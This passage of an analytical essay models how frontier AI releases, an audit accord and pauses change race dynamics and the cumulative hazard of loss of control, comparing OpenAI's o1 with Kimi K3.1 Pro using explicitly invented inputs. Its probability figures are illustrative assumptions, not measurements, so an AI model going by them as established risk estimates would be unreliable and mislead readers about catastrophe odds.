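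According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord leaves the reward for arriving early unchanged, so labs have just as much reason to hurry as before. It could still reduce risk by making labs do more or better safety work. If audits somehow led every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, close to the figure for two labs. The labs would give up some of the extra safety by racing harder, raising their research share to 75%. If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the probability would fall to 63% if the labs kept their current pace, but they would speed up, leaving it at 66%.

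The accord requires neither change, so these figures show only what a much more demanding version might achieve. The model also doesn't measure how well auditors catch dangerous behaviour, though catching it is the accord's main purpose. The accord doesn't require the companies to publish audit results either. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that publishing them might help rivals to pace together if it let them see sooner whether one of them was pulling ahead.

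### What decides the comparison outside the model

The model holds constant some factors that vary between real releases, including how near the frontier is to a dangerous threshold. The AI Futures Project argues that time late in the takeoff is the most valuable, because going too fast is riskier then and smarter AI can help with safety research. It argues that the effect of slowing down earlier depends on where the risk is concentrated.

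Gan's formulas give the opposite result. A one-month pause at the start of the takeoff lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.11, because the extra safety knowledge protects all the months that follow and waiting is still fairly safe. The same pause halfway up the capability scale lowers it by only about 0.035, even though three quarters of the hazard still lies ahead, because waiting is itself dangerous by then. But Gan assumes that a month of safety research achieves the same amount at every stage. If the later month achieved twice as much, the two pauses would reduce hazard about equally, and if it achieved more than that, the later pause would reduce it more. Whether a late push does more harm than an early one therefore depends largely on how much advanced AI helps safety researchers.

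The effect on risk also depends on how the leader uses its lead. If a release brings dangerous capabilities forward by a month and the leader later uses its longer lead to wait a month, those capabilities arrive on their original date, provided that no rival reaches them first. Pushing the frontier to gain a lead therefore gains little time at best. It reduces risk only if the leader also does more safety work than it otherwise would have, perhaps with the money the release earns. The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models, and that a year is enough to reduce the risk substantially if the United States uses it wisely.

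Developers also differ in how careful they are. In the version of Gan's model where each lab carries its own hazard, adding a third lab would raise the probability of catastrophe from 56% to 75% if it were as dangerous as the others, or to 68% if it were half as dangerous. A careful newcomer can therefore still do harm by hurrying the others and by adding some danger of its own. It could lower the total risk if it replaced a more reckless developer or persuaded others to copy its precautions.

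The effect of a release may fade before a dangerous capability arrives. If rivals would soon have matched the new model anyway, m may be close to zero by then, though a new method can make a lasting difference. The leader's next model may also reopen a gap that a release narrowed, but if the leader disbanded a safety team in the meantime, that team may not come back.

Finally, a release changes rivals' behaviour only to the extent that it surprises them. The labs in Gan's model know one another's plans, so a release on the expected date would change nothing. Suppose a completely unexpected model would make the leader speed up by a month. If the leader had already thought the release 80% likely and planned accordingly, the release itself might cause about a fifth of that speedup, or six days. The rest would have come earlier, when the leader learned what the follower could do.

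### Two releases compared

OpenAI's o1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro differ on most of these points:

| | o1, September 2024 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Frontier-pushing | Gap-closing |
| Nearness to danger | Before AI did much of the leading companies' research | After AI had sharply accelerated research at Anthropic |
| Duration | Long, because other developers adopted the method | Short so far: the lag grew from 64 days to 93 within a month |
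| Surprise to rivals | Probably large, because it showed that a new method worked | Probably small, because Moonshot had released K3 three months earlier |
| The developer's care | Access only through OpenAI's own services | Open weights, after Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data |

Invented inputs can show how the sum works. Suppose that releasing o1, as opposed to training it, brought later models forward by one month. Suppose also that a month of safety work in 2024 was worth a third as much as a month during the takeoff, because researchers could learn less from the models of the time. At 8.3% a month, the release would then have added about 0.028 to cumulative hazard, or 0.7 percentage points to a 75% risk.

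Suppose a completely unexpected release of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have made the leaders hurry by one week, but they already thought the release 80% likely. It then hurried them by only a fifth of a week, which adds about 0.004, or 0.1 percentage points. On these figures, o1 did seven times as much harm.

A small cut in safety work could reverse the order. The safety programme in Gan's companion paper lowered cumulative hazard by 0.67. If the leaders had such a programme and Kimi's release led them to give up 5% of its benefit, A would be 0.034. Kimi's total would then be 0.038, about a third more than o1's. Outsiders would struggle to notice a 5% cut in a company's safety work, let alone trace it to one competitor's model, although they can date a release to the day.

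This comparison covers only loss of control. Kimi's open weights may also help people who want to misuse them, which would add to the harm from its release. For o1, the weakest figure is the one month of lost time. If OpenAI's rivals would have found the method just as soon without seeing o1, almost no time was lost. If they would have needed another six months, much more than one month was lost, and Kimi's release would not be the more harmful of the two even if it led to a 5% cut in the leaders' safety work.
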